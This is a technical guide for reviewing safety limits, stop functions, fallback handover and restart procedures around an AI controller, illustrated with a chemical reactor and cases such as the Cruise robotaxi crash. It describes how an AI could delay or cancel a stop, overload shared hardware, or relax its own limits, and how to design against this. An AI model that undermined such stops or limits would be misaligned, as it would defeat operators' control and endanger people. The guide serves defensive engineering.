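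The AI can also affect the overshoot used to derive the limit. The 8 °C overshoot depends on how much unreacted feed is in the vessel when the valve closes, and more builds up at 75 °C than at 80 °C. If engineers measured the overshoot only at the usual 80 °C, the figure may be too low when the AI can hold the reactor at 75 °C for hours and then raise the setpoint. The reviewer should ask for the overshoot under the worst operating conditions the AI can create.

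### Enforcing the limits outside the AI

The simplest way to enforce the limits is a clamp, which is fixed logic between the AI and the controller that replaces any setpoint above 85 °C with 85 °C and any below 75 °C with 75 °C. A clamp needs no model of the plant, but it assumes that every value in the range is safe in every state. To check the clamp, the reviewer can have someone send it 200 °C, an old value, no value and NaN (the code for "not a number"), then read what arrives at the controller. The NaN test matters because a comparison such as "is this greater than 85?" is false for NaN, so a carelessly written clamp lets it through.

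A rate limiter restricts how fast the setpoint may move. At 0.5 °C a minute, the AI needs 20 minutes to raise the setpoint from 75 to 85 °C, which gives the built-up feed time to react. The designer has assumed that the plant can follow a change at this speed. A reviewer can test this by requesting the full step and plotting the vessel temperature against the setpoint. When the AI reconnects after a fault, the limiter should start from the setpoint in use, because the setpoint may jump if the limiter starts from the AI's last request.

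Clamps and rate limiters look only at the command. A control barrier function also takes account of the plant's state. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a command u must meet when the plant is in state x:

rate of change of h(x) under u ≥ −α(h(x))

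Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. This means h may fall quickly far from the edge but only slowly near it, and must not fall at all on the edge.

Suppose a filter sits between the reactor's ordinary controller and the cooling valve and is meant to keep the vessel below 90 °C, well short of the trip. With T as the temperature, the designer sets h = 90 − T and lets α multiply h by 0.2 per minute. The condition becomes

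rise in T per minute ≤ 0.2 × (90 − T).

At 80 °C the vessel may warm by at most 2 °C a minute, at 85 °C by at most 1 °C a minute, and at 90 °C not at all. If a disturbance has pushed it to 91 °C, it must cool by at least 0.2 °C a minute. If the reaction would heat the vessel by 4 °C a minute at 85 °C without cooling, the filter requires at least 3 °C a minute of cooling. If the controller requests 2.5, the filter raises it to 3, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. The filter leaves a request for 3.5 unchanged.

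The filter's figure of 4 °C a minute comes from a model of the reaction. If the true figure is always 0.5 °C a minute higher, the vessel can settle at 92.5 °C, where the cooling the filter requires just balances the extra heat. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) analyses this effect in general and gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a region somewhat larger than the intended one. The reviewer should ask for the largest plausible model error and the resulting temperature limit.

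The example also assumes enough cooling is available. On a hot afternoon the fully open valve might supply only 2.5 °C of cooling a minute, and then no command meets the condition at 85 °C. For plants with limited actuators, Ames and colleagues describe how to find a smaller safe region. For each state, the designer works out what would happen if a backup action began now, and counts the state as safe only if the whole path stays within the limits. The trip point comes from a hand calculation of the same kind, since 105 °C is the highest reading from which cutting the feed still keeps the vessel from passing 120 °C.

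Delay can also stop the filter from working. If the cooling water first has to cool a jacket around the vessel, moving the valve has no immediate effect on how fast the vessel warms. The valve command then doesn't appear in the inequality, so the filter has nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an example in which this happens even with unlimited actuator power. Extended versions of the method handle the delay by adding the rate of change of h to the condition. A reviewer who isn't a control theorist can still ask the supplier to show where the valve command appears in the inequality.

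A predictive safety filter takes the plant's current state and the AI's proposed command, and searches for a sequence of commands over, say, the next ten minutes. The first command must be as close as possible to the proposal. Every predicted state must stay within the limits, and the last must lie in a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If the AI proposes 85 °C on the hot afternoon, the filter can predict that the cooling valve will run out of travel in six minutes, and lower the setpoint now. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter designed to work with any trial-and-error learning algorithm.

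In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that the guarantee depends on the model and that minor deviations can make the filter fail, because a small error may leave the plant in a state from which the search finds no acceptable sequence. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the plant back towards the safe region. The reviewer should ask what the filter sends to the plant when its search fails or takes too long. For the reactor, it should send a command to cut the feed.

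Suppliers can allow for model error by tightening the limits in advance, but they need a bound on that error to do so. The bound may be too small if it comes from a learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that one common statistical method gives overconfident estimates when the designer has assumed the wrong form of equation. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a learned approximation of its industrial filter for cases with little computing time. The formal guarantee applies only to the exact version, so the reviewer needs to know which version runs in the plant.

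Some suppliers may instead say that they trained the AI to respect the limits. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common method, which keeps the expected total of violations below a set threshold. An AI could meet that threshold and still overheat the reactor once in a thousand runs. Such training may reduce demands on the trip, but it doesn't enforce the envelope.

None of these filters replaces the trip. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* places a neural-network controller for heavy machinery under two safety layers with different authority (Heydari Shahna, 2025). The reactor can follow the same pattern, with a filter that corrects commands and the separate trip behind it.

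### When a permitted command is dangerous

A setpoint of 85 °C is harmless on a cool morning when the cooling valve is half open, but it can lead to a trip on the hot afternoon in the hazard study. A fixed limit on the setpoint alone would either allow 85 °C in both conditions or block it in both.

The problem is more serious when people control machines by typing instructions to a language model. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, cite a spray-coating machine whose values a language model can change with no safety check between the model and the controller. They asked whether language models could act as that check. In one of their tests, an operator asks to open the inlet valve of a mixing tank. The model should allow this if the tank is 50 percent full and refuse if it is 96 percent full.

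One test used 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and in 12 pairs the states differed in a single variable. Four models judged the commands under three conditions: with the text alone, with the safety rules added, and with both the rules and the current state added. A model got credit for a pair only if both its answers were right. The wider test included 50 combinations of command and state, 33 of them unsafe. Each model answered every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted.

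| Model | Correct pairs, text only | Correct pairs, with rules | Correct pairs, with rules and state | Correct answers out of 50, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Without the state, both prompts in a pair were identical, so the three isolated successes came from random variation between answers. With text alone, Mistral 7B allowed every command and got 17 of 50 right, while the larger Mistral Small denied every command and got 33 right. Mistral Small scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones, so the gap does not show that it is safer. Llama's score with the state was similarly misleading. It got 34 of 50 right by denying almost every command, but got no pairs right.

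Taukoor and colleagues also tested two models made to flag harmful text, without giving either one the machine's state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

The test is small, the researchers wrote it themselves, and nobody ran the commands on a machine. The four models are also small, so a stronger one would probably do better when given the state. But even a stronger model would fail without the state, because the text doesn't contain the answer. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was inevitable because the same rules had supplied the correct answers. Still, the result means that a plant with written interlock rules has little reason to use a language model to apply them.

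For the reactor, the designer could cap the setpoint at 80 °C at all times, which reduces output on cool days, or use fixed logic to calculate the cap from the plant's state. For example, the logic might allow the AI up to 85 °C while the cooling valve is less than 70 percent open, then lower the cap in a straight line to 80 °C at 90 percent open. At 80 percent open, the cap would be 82.5 °C. The reviewer can adapt the paired test by asking the supplier for pairs of plant states in which the same setpoint should pass in one and fail in the other, then running both through the installed logic.

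The calculated cap depends on an up-to-date measurement. If the valve's position sensor sticks at 60 percent, the logic permits 85 °C on the hot afternoon. Taukoor and colleagues gave their models only clean, current values, so their scores don't cover this case. They also warn that the state can change between the check and the action. The reactor's logic should therefore recalculate the cap continuously and lower a setpoint it has already accepted if the cap falls below it.

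### Whether learning may change the limits

A design in which learning alters the envelope fails Samizo-AITL's checklist at once. Read literally, the checklist's rule requiring fixed constants would also exclude the cap that depends on valve position, because the cap's value changes from hour to hour. That seems too strict, since people wrote the cap's formula, anyone can calculate its result, and the formula doesn't change with experience. The rule makes more sense if it requires only the formula to be fixed.

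The T2 explosion is a good argument for keeping learning out of the limits. The company had made 174 batches before the one that exploded. A program that relaxed its limits a little after each batch without an explosion would have kept relaxing them, even though the data contained almost nothing about what happens above 199 °C. Accidents are rare, so operating data mostly describes the region where the limits don't matter. Training that rewards output or savings also favors relaxing a limit, because the limit often reduces both. And a limit that moves after approval no longer matches the derivation or the tests that the reviewer accepted.

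But people do get fixed limits wrong. In March 2005, General Electric told the US nuclear regulator that its computer analyses of one kind of pressure loss had relied on automatic trips that might not act as assumed. New calculations showed that some reactors could break one of their four safety limits before another automatic response ended the event. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem*, the owners of 28 of the 34 US reactors of this type obtained permission to fix the problem over the following decade or more. This case strongly supports revising limits when better evidence appears, but it is weaker support for letting software revise them, because engineers found the error by examining an assumption.

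Learning is better justified when a system is too complicated for a hand calculation. Whether a car close to losing its grip is safe depends on several quantities, such as its speed, steering angle and how far it is already sliding. A fixed cap on steering angle would be either too loose at high speed or too strict for parking. Engineers can in principle compute the exact safe region, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) therefore trains a model to approximate that region and uses it to correct human drivers at the limits of handling.

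In the vehicle example, the system learns the limit before use, not in service. Engineers can freeze a learned limit, test it and submit it for approval like any other component. Freezing it also fits TR 5469's ban on learning in service at levels A1 to C. A learned limit counts as level A1, like the reactor's thermal camera, if the plant relies on it to meet its risk target.

To justify an exception, a supplier should first show that a hand-derived limit would be unsafe or would make the system unusable. The reactor's AI fails this test because its envelope has only a few variables. For a system that passes, the learned limit should operate inside a fixed outer limit with its own trip, so that even the worst learning error leads to a stop. The learned limit should be able to tighten the outer limit but never loosen it. Tightening also needs a check, because a learned temperature cap that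 kept the reactor too cold would let unreacted feed build up.

The supplier then needs to show how wrong the learned limit can be. The nuclear standard's 95 percent criterion is a starting point. If a supplier tests 59 independent cases and uses the largest error as the allowance, there is at least 95 percent confidence that the allowance covers 95 percent of such cases. But up to one case in 20 may still exceed it, and the calculation holds only for conditions like those in the test. An AI optimizing for output may also steer the plant towards states where the learned limit is too permissive. The supplier should therefore deliberately search for such states, and the system should return to a fixed, conservative limit whenever its inputs leave the tested range.

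Changes after approval need a new decision. The US chemical rules require a technical basis, an assessment of the effect on safety and an authorisation before a company changes a covered process. An overnight update by a learning program would skip all three. Some laws also ban learning that alters limits in a hazardous way (see the section on laws). Learning can still help engineers find limits worth reconsidering. If a model shows that the reactor has spare cooling capacity every winter, engineers can derive a higher setpoint range for when the cooling water is cold, test it and submit it for review.

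## Checking that the system can be stopped in time

A trip set at 100 °C protects the reactor only if the feed valve closes soon enough afterwards. The reviewer has to confirm that the AI can't prevent the stop, and that the stop finishes before the vessel reaches 120 °C.

### What the stop function must do

| Requirement | How the reviewer can check it on the reactor |
|---|---|
| The decision is deterministic | Replay the same recorded readings several times and compare both the decisions and their timing |
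| The stop works without the AI | Unplug the AI's computer, then raise a test sensor past 100 °C |
| The AI cannot delay or cancel a stop | Start a stop, then send every message the AI's login permits, including new setpoints, mode changes and resets |
| A person can reach it | Time an operator's walk to the stop button, then press it with the control-room screens switched off |
| Loss of the AI's signal triggers a response | Freeze the AI program, cut its network cable and cut its power, one at a time |
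| The system logs every stop | Look for the readings, the decision and the moment the valve reached its closed position |

Deterministic logic needs predictable timing too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype that stops a robot when a person comes too close. They warn that software on inexpensive computers like theirs sometimes takes far longer than usual, so the time budget has to use the worst delay rather than the average. During design, a language model helped them turn a machinery safety standard into a rule for the minimum distance, which fixed code applies in operation. But the measured distance comes from a neural network that looks for people in camera images, and if the network misses someone, the fixed code lets the robot keep moving. The reviewer should therefore trace the decision back to the sensor.

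To keep the AI from cancelling a stop, designers have to restrict which components can command the switch. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for unmanned aircraft, requires the switch to accept commands only from the safety monitor. Delay is harder to rule out, because an AI that shares a processor or network with the stop logic could slow a stop by overloading the shared hardware. The simplest remedy is separate hardware. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a second shutdown path that should be as independent as possible of the working channel, so that it still acts whatever goes wrong in that channel. The section on design faults covers the shared faults that can defeat such a path.

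The system needs a separate way to detect loss of the AI's signal, because the ordinary controller would otherwise keep holding the last setpoint. Engineers usually add a heartbeat for this. Suppose the reactor's AI adds one to a counter every ten seconds. A counter is better than a steady "healthy" signal, which a frozen program can leave switched on. If the counter stops changing for 30 seconds, fixed logic removes the AI from control and moves the setpoint to 80 °C at the permitted 0.5 °C a minute. On a hot afternoon this may push the cooling valve past 90 percent open, and the existing logic would then cut the feed two minutes later. A heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so the logic also needs to check that the AI's values are plausible.

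Operators need one control that disconnects the AI and another that stops the reactor. The procedure should let them use either without asking permission. At the reactor, a phone call like the ones at Yokkaichi could use up much of the time they have to act.

### The time budget

The trip temperature in the previous section was based on a response time of 60 seconds. The sensor takes 10 seconds, because heat has to pass through its metal sleeve. The logic takes 5 seconds to confirm that the reading isn't a brief spike, and the feed valve takes 45 seconds to close. If deposits slowed the valve to 120 seconds, the full response would take 135 seconds.

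| | As designed | With the slow valve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 10 s | 10 s |
| Logic | 5 s | 5 s |
| Feed valve | 45 s | 120 s |
| Total response | 60 s | 135 s |
| True temperature at the trip point, allowing for sensor error | 101 °C | 101 °C |
| Rise during the response, at 6 °C a minute | 6 °C | 13.5 °C |
| Overshoot after the feed stops | 8 °C | 8 °C |
| Peak temperature | 115 °C | 122.5 °C |

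The slow valve closes every time the trip commands it, so it would pass a functional test that checked only whether it closes. It fails the review because the vessel peaks 2.5 °C above the temperature at which runaway begins. The valve would have to close within 95 seconds to keep the peak at 120 °C, and even then there would be no reserve.

The owner can repair the valve or lower the trip point. With a 120-second valve, a trip at 92.5 °C brings the peak back to 115 °C. But that trip point is only 7.5 °C above the AI's highest setpoint, so ordinary disturbances would cause more needless trips.

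ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Testers can easily miss part of this time. Feeding a false 100 °C signal into the logic skips the sensor's 10-second delay, and a valve closed on an empty pipe may move faster than it would against flowing feed. Between tests, if the log records the valve's closing time at every stop, engineers can see it slow from 45 seconds to 60 or 70 and repair the valve before the reserve is gone.

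### Cutting power, stopping under control, or holding

Designers also have to decide what kind of stop they want. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 has three categories, summarized in *ARC-2*, a draft proposal for supervising robots (Eide and Holt, 2026).

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A raised load may fall, and heavy parts may coast |
| 1 | The controller slows the machine to a halt, then power goes off | The controller has to work until the machine is at rest |
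| 2 | The controller brings the machine to a halt and keeps the power on | The machine may move again if the controller fails, so separate equipment has to monitor the hold |

The standard covers machines, but the reactor presents the same choice. If the feed valve has a spring that shuts it when power is lost, cutting its power resembles category 0. The stirrer and cooling have to keep running, which is closer to category 2. A single emergency button that cut all power would stop the stirrer and cooling as well as the feed. The reviewer should ask what each pump, valve and motor does when someone presses the button, and whether a power failure has the same effect.

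### Handing over to a fallback controller

Stopping the reactor completely is often unnecessary. If the AI sends erratic setpoints while the vessel is at 83 °C and the cooling works, the ordinary controller can hold 80 °C without the AI, and production can continue. But that controller is no use if the cooling water has failed. The reactor therefore needs a handover to the ordinary controller for faults in the AI, and a stop for faults in the plant or a failed handover.

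The usual design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. Lui Sha developed the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or change any items. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

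There is often no single right answer to check a control command against. Simplex instead checks whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. If so, it allows the command, even a poor one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

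Engineers now call this and similar methods run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers that nobody can fully verify. The method limits the controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold, but does not verify the controller itself.

ASTM first published its standard on run-time assurance in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard describes four trusted parts around the untrusted function. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor watches for unsafe behavior, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. The monitor acts at a trigger threshold inside the outer bounds that the system must never cross. If the system crosses those bounds, run-time assurance has failed.

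Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, add that the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise need. They also require a working monitor and a working recovery function at every operating point. On the hot afternoon, the reactor's fallback controller has almost no cooling left, so cutting the feed has to serve as the recovery function.

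### Calculating when to switch

The handover has to begin while the fallback controller can still succeed. For a car approaching a wall, the distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

A car traveling at 20 meters per second, with a one-second delay before it brakes at 5 meters per second squared, needs 20 + 40 = 60 meters to stop. A monitor that waits until the car is 50 meters from an obstacle can't prevent the crash.

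The reactor works in a similar way. Suppose the fallback controller must keep the temperature reading below 95 °C, five degrees short of the trip. Cold water takes 30 seconds to have any effect. After that, the warming slows by 1 °C a minute every minute. If the vessel is warming at r °C a minute when the cold water starts, it will warm by another 0.5r + r²/2 degrees before the temperature stops rising.

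| Rate of rise at handover | Further rise | Latest temperature for handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C a minute | 1 °C | 94 °C |
| 2 °C a minute | 3 °C | 92 °C |
| 3 °C a minute | 6 °C | 89 °C |
| 4 °C a minute | 10 °C | 85 °C |

A single handover temperature of 90 °C would interrupt the AI too early in a slow rise and too late in a fast one. The designer should also subtract a margin from the handover temperature for model error and for the time between checks. If the temperature is rising at 4 °C a minute, it can rise 1 °C between checks made every 15 seconds. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with the timing problem by designing a separate backup controller for each checking interval.

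Engineers can calculate a boundary like this in advance and store it, so the monitor needs only a quick comparison. For systems with many variables, the calculation may be impractical or produce a boundary so cautious that the AI rarely operates. The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. Every few seconds, a program predicts the state after the AI's next command and simulates the fallback from there. It tests the predicted path as the predictive safety filter does and blocks the command if the path fails.

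Simulation handles changing conditions better because the program can use the current cooling-water temperature. But *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. Checking only a few points along the path can also miss a brief violation between them. A method that looks only one control period ahead needs less computation. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this method's guarantee is only as good as its precomputed safety conditions, and restrictive conditions make it too conservative. With any of these methods, the reviewer should ask which plant conditions the calculation covered and what the monitor does outside them.

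The logic must also specify when the fallback returns control to the AI. If it does so as soon as the temperature drops below the boundary, the AI may immediately push the temperature back above it, and the two controllers can alternate every few seconds. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition, covered in the next section, is met.

When the main controller changes, engineers needn't recalculate the boundary on the reactor, because the calculation doesn't involve the AI. But a new model might reach the boundary ten times as often, which would place more demands on the fallback and the trip and invalidate the reliability calculation. Supporters of run-time assurance are therefore only partly right that engineers needn't repeat the safety verification after such a change. ASTM also tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly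 designed main function.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Klüver and colleagues point out that a standstill is not a safe state for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a heart pacemaker. In such systems, the protective action has to keep something running, and triggering it unnecessarily can do harm.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16s is a run-time assurance system in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* ranks the system's requirements: first doing no harm, then not interfering with the pilot, then preventing collisions.

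This order affects how a system should respond to a fault. If a subsystem that supports the F-16's recovery fails, the system must not start an automatic maneuver, because bad data could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. In the reactor's trip system, a failed sensor should usually count as a reason to stop the reactor. A reviewer therefore can't apply the rule "stop on any fault" to every system.

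Eide and Holt describe a similar problem with a robot that is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. They propose that the robot first slow down and bring the patient to a supported position, then ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop. A collision or excessive force can still trigger an immediate stop. The proposal includes no test results and sets no times for the steps. The reviewer would have to ask for those times, because each step delays the stop. On the reactor, there is time for a graded response if the AI loses its connection at 80 °C, but not once the vessel has reached 100 °C.

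Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because they fall over when the power goes off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a feasibility study by four Siemens researchers, examines how much of a conventional safety system would still work on such a robot. In the study, a Unitree G1 robot picks up small cubes beside a conveyor, in a work area of 3 by 1.5 meters. A light curtain guards the open side. When someone crosses it, a safety controller sends a wireless signal, and the robot's own balancing software brings it to a standing halt.

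Established methods can assess every part of the stop chain up to the wireless signal. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, two monitored switches then cut the power, and the whole chain fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours. The humanoid relies on its balancing software instead of those switches. That software runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has established its failure rate, so the failure rate of the complete stop is unknown too, however reliable the light curtain is.

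A walking robot can topple if it halts too abruptly, so a harder stop isn't always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first, and the time budget must allow for this slower case.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's movement takes up to one second. This total includes the measured wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but the system may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 meters a second. At that speed, a person covers about 1.8 meters in 1.1 seconds and about 2 meters in 1.27 seconds. The cell is only 3 meters long, and the robot may be walking towards the person as well.

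The team also cut the wireless connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced halt every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, but the slowest stop exceeded the 1.1-second budget. Twelve stops without a fall are also too few to show high reliability. At 95 percent confidence, the fall rate for such stops could be as high as 22 percent.

For now, a reviewer should treat a fall as a separate hazard. Ding and colleagues suggest restricting the walking speed, limiting how often the robot has to stop, and adding physical protection against falls. Keeping people out of the area the robot could fall into is probably the most convincing measure, because it doesn't depend on the balancing software.

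### Sensor voting and needless stops

Even where stopping is safe, needless stops can lead people to disable or override the safety system. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off. Reactor operators might likewise override a trip that keeps shutting down production. ASTM therefore recommends that designers state an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification.

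Designers can adjust the balance by using several sensors and choosing how many must agree. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can stop the reactor. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, at least two must read high.

Suppose each sensor misses a real high temperature on 1 demand in 100, and the sensors fail independently. A one-out-of-two arrangement misses it only when both sensors do, which happens on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. A two-out-of-three arrangement misses it when any two sensors do. There are three such pairs, so this happens on about 3 demands in 10,000.

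Suppose also that each sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years, and that technicians take a day to repair it. Two sensors that can each stop the reactor will cause a needless stop about every five years. With two-out-of-three voting, a needless stop happens only if a second sensor gives a false reading while the first is being repaired. The three sensors together produce 0.3 false readings a year, and the chance of a second during the repair is 0.2 ÷ 365, so there is one needless stop in about 6,000 years.

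These figures are too optimistic because one cause can affect every sensor. For example, technicians may calibrate them all with the same faulty instrument. Ding and colleagues cite a conservative assumption that 10 percent of failures have a shared cause.

| Arrangement | Missed stops per 10,000 demands, all failures independent | Missed stops per 10,000 demands, 10 percent shared | Needless stops, 10 percent shared |
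|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 | 11 | One in about 5 years |
| Two out of three | 3 | 12 | One in about 100 years |

With shared failures included, the two arrangements miss almost the same number of real demands, but two-out-of-three voting causes far fewer needless stops. That makes it the better choice for the reactor if the owner can afford a third sensor. It still isn't good enough for the version with AI, whose complete stop function must fail on no more than 5 demands in 10,000. The sensors alone would exceed that limit, even without counting failures of the logic or the valve. More frequent testing and sensors of different types would help. Voting among sensors doesn't make the feed valve more reliable, so the design may also need a second valve in series.

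The reviewer should ask what the voting logic does when it detects that one of three sensors is dead. If it counts the dead sensor as a vote to stop, either remaining sensor can stop the reactor. If it ignores the dead sensor but still requires two votes, both of the others must work, and the chance of a missed stop rises to about 2 in 100, twice that of a single sensor. The same problem arises if an AI model is one of the three voters. Whenever the model misses a danger, both sensors must detect it. A model that can only request a stop, like the one with the thermal camera, avoids this problem.

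## Checking the return to normal operation

The trip shuts off the reactor's feed, which soon brings the temperature back below 100 °C and clears the condition that caused the stop, even if nobody has fixed the fault. If the cooling valve is still jammed when an operator reopens the feed, the vessel heats up again.

The plant is also in an unusual state after a stop. The vessel may hold unreacted feed, and the controllers may have spent hours calculating corrections that had no effect. The AI's training data may include few such states, since most of it came from steady production. The people who decide on the restart also know that the owner loses output every hour the plant is stopped. The reviewer therefore has to settle the recovery sequence before approval, when there is no pressure to restart.

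### Conditions for each step

The Samizo-AITL checklist describes each step between its four modes in only a few words. A system moves from safe to diagnostic once its state has stabilized, to limited once someone has isolated the cause, and to normal once conditions are restored. A usable procedure also needs measurable conditions, a named person for each decision and a record. For the reactor, such a procedure might look like this.

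| Mode | Entry condition | Who authorises it | Evidence recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The process reaches a limit, equipment detects a fault or someone presses the stop button | Nobody, since the stop must not wait for permission | Readings before and after the stop, closing time of the feed valve, the AI's last requests and its software version |
| Diagnostic | Vessel below 85 °C and not warming for 30 minutes, stirrer and cooling running, almost no unreacted feed in a sample | Shift supervisor | Temperature trend and sample result |
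| Limited | Technicians have found the cause, repaired it and tested both the repair and the trip | Shift supervisor and process engineer together | Cause, test results and the temporary limits |
| Normal | No new stop during limited operation, in conditions like those of the original fault | A safety engineer who has no production target | Trends from limited operation and the signed decision |

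Resetting the trip should only permit a restart. A separate command should open the feed, so that nobody restarts the reactor by clearing an alarm.

The checklist's diagram has no arrow back to safe mode from the diagnostic or limited mode. The reactor needs to be able to return to safe mode from either one, because a second fault can occur during the repair or the trial. After any new stop, the sequence should begin again from safe mode.

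If a fault in the plant remains unexplained, the reactor should stay stopped. If the unexplained fault is in the AI and the plant is sound, production can continue without the AI for as long as necessary.

### Why a stopped system may not jump to normal

The checklist forbids going directly from safe to normal because this skips the search for the cause and restores the AI's full authority at once. Suppose the reactor restarts automatically after each trip, and a persistent fault trips it again every 30 minutes. Over an eight-hour night, that makes 16 demands on a stop function whose reliability calculation assumed one a year. The checklist also forbids going directly from diagnostic to normal, because the diagnosis may be wrong and limited operation tests it while the AI can do less damage.

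On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car braked but ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, began moving again about a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her some 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise (2024), the company that operated the car, published investigations by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

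The car's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. The laser sensors it used to locate the impact detected only the woman's raised leg just before the collision, and the software wrongly registered a side impact. It therefore started a pullover into the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. The car stopped for good only after a mismatch between its wheel rotations triggered a separate fault response. Exponent, which examined the car's records for Cruise, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

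According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The decision to move had relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The same mistake could happen in the reactor if a faulty sensor caused the stop and the restart condition used that sensor. At least one piece of evidence for leaving the safe state should come from a different source.

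Moving a car after a collision can make sense, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Koopman agrees that clearing the lane quickly is desirable, and suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. But he recommends that after a detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. Staff connected in five seconds in this case, so waiting for them would have added little delay.

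Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between about 5 and 39 percent, so road testing would probably have missed the problem. A reviewer who asked what information the car needed before moving again would have been more likely to find it.

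Cruise kept its other driverless cars in service after the crash and paused the fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. A recovery procedure should also cover identical units. If the plant had four reactors with the same AI, and the AI appeared to be the cause of a stop at one of them, the procedure should require disconnecting the AI from all four.

### When an automatic restart is acceptable

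Suppose a network switch reboots and the reactor loses contact with its AI for 40 seconds. The ordinary controller takes over, the temperature stays near 80 °C and no process limit is reached. The logic could reasonably readmit the AI automatically, with a narrow setpoint range, if the log shows the reboot and the AI's values are plausible. It should notify the operator when it does so, and should readmit the AI automatically only once a day. If contact is lost again the same day, the logic should keep the AI out until someone has found the cause.

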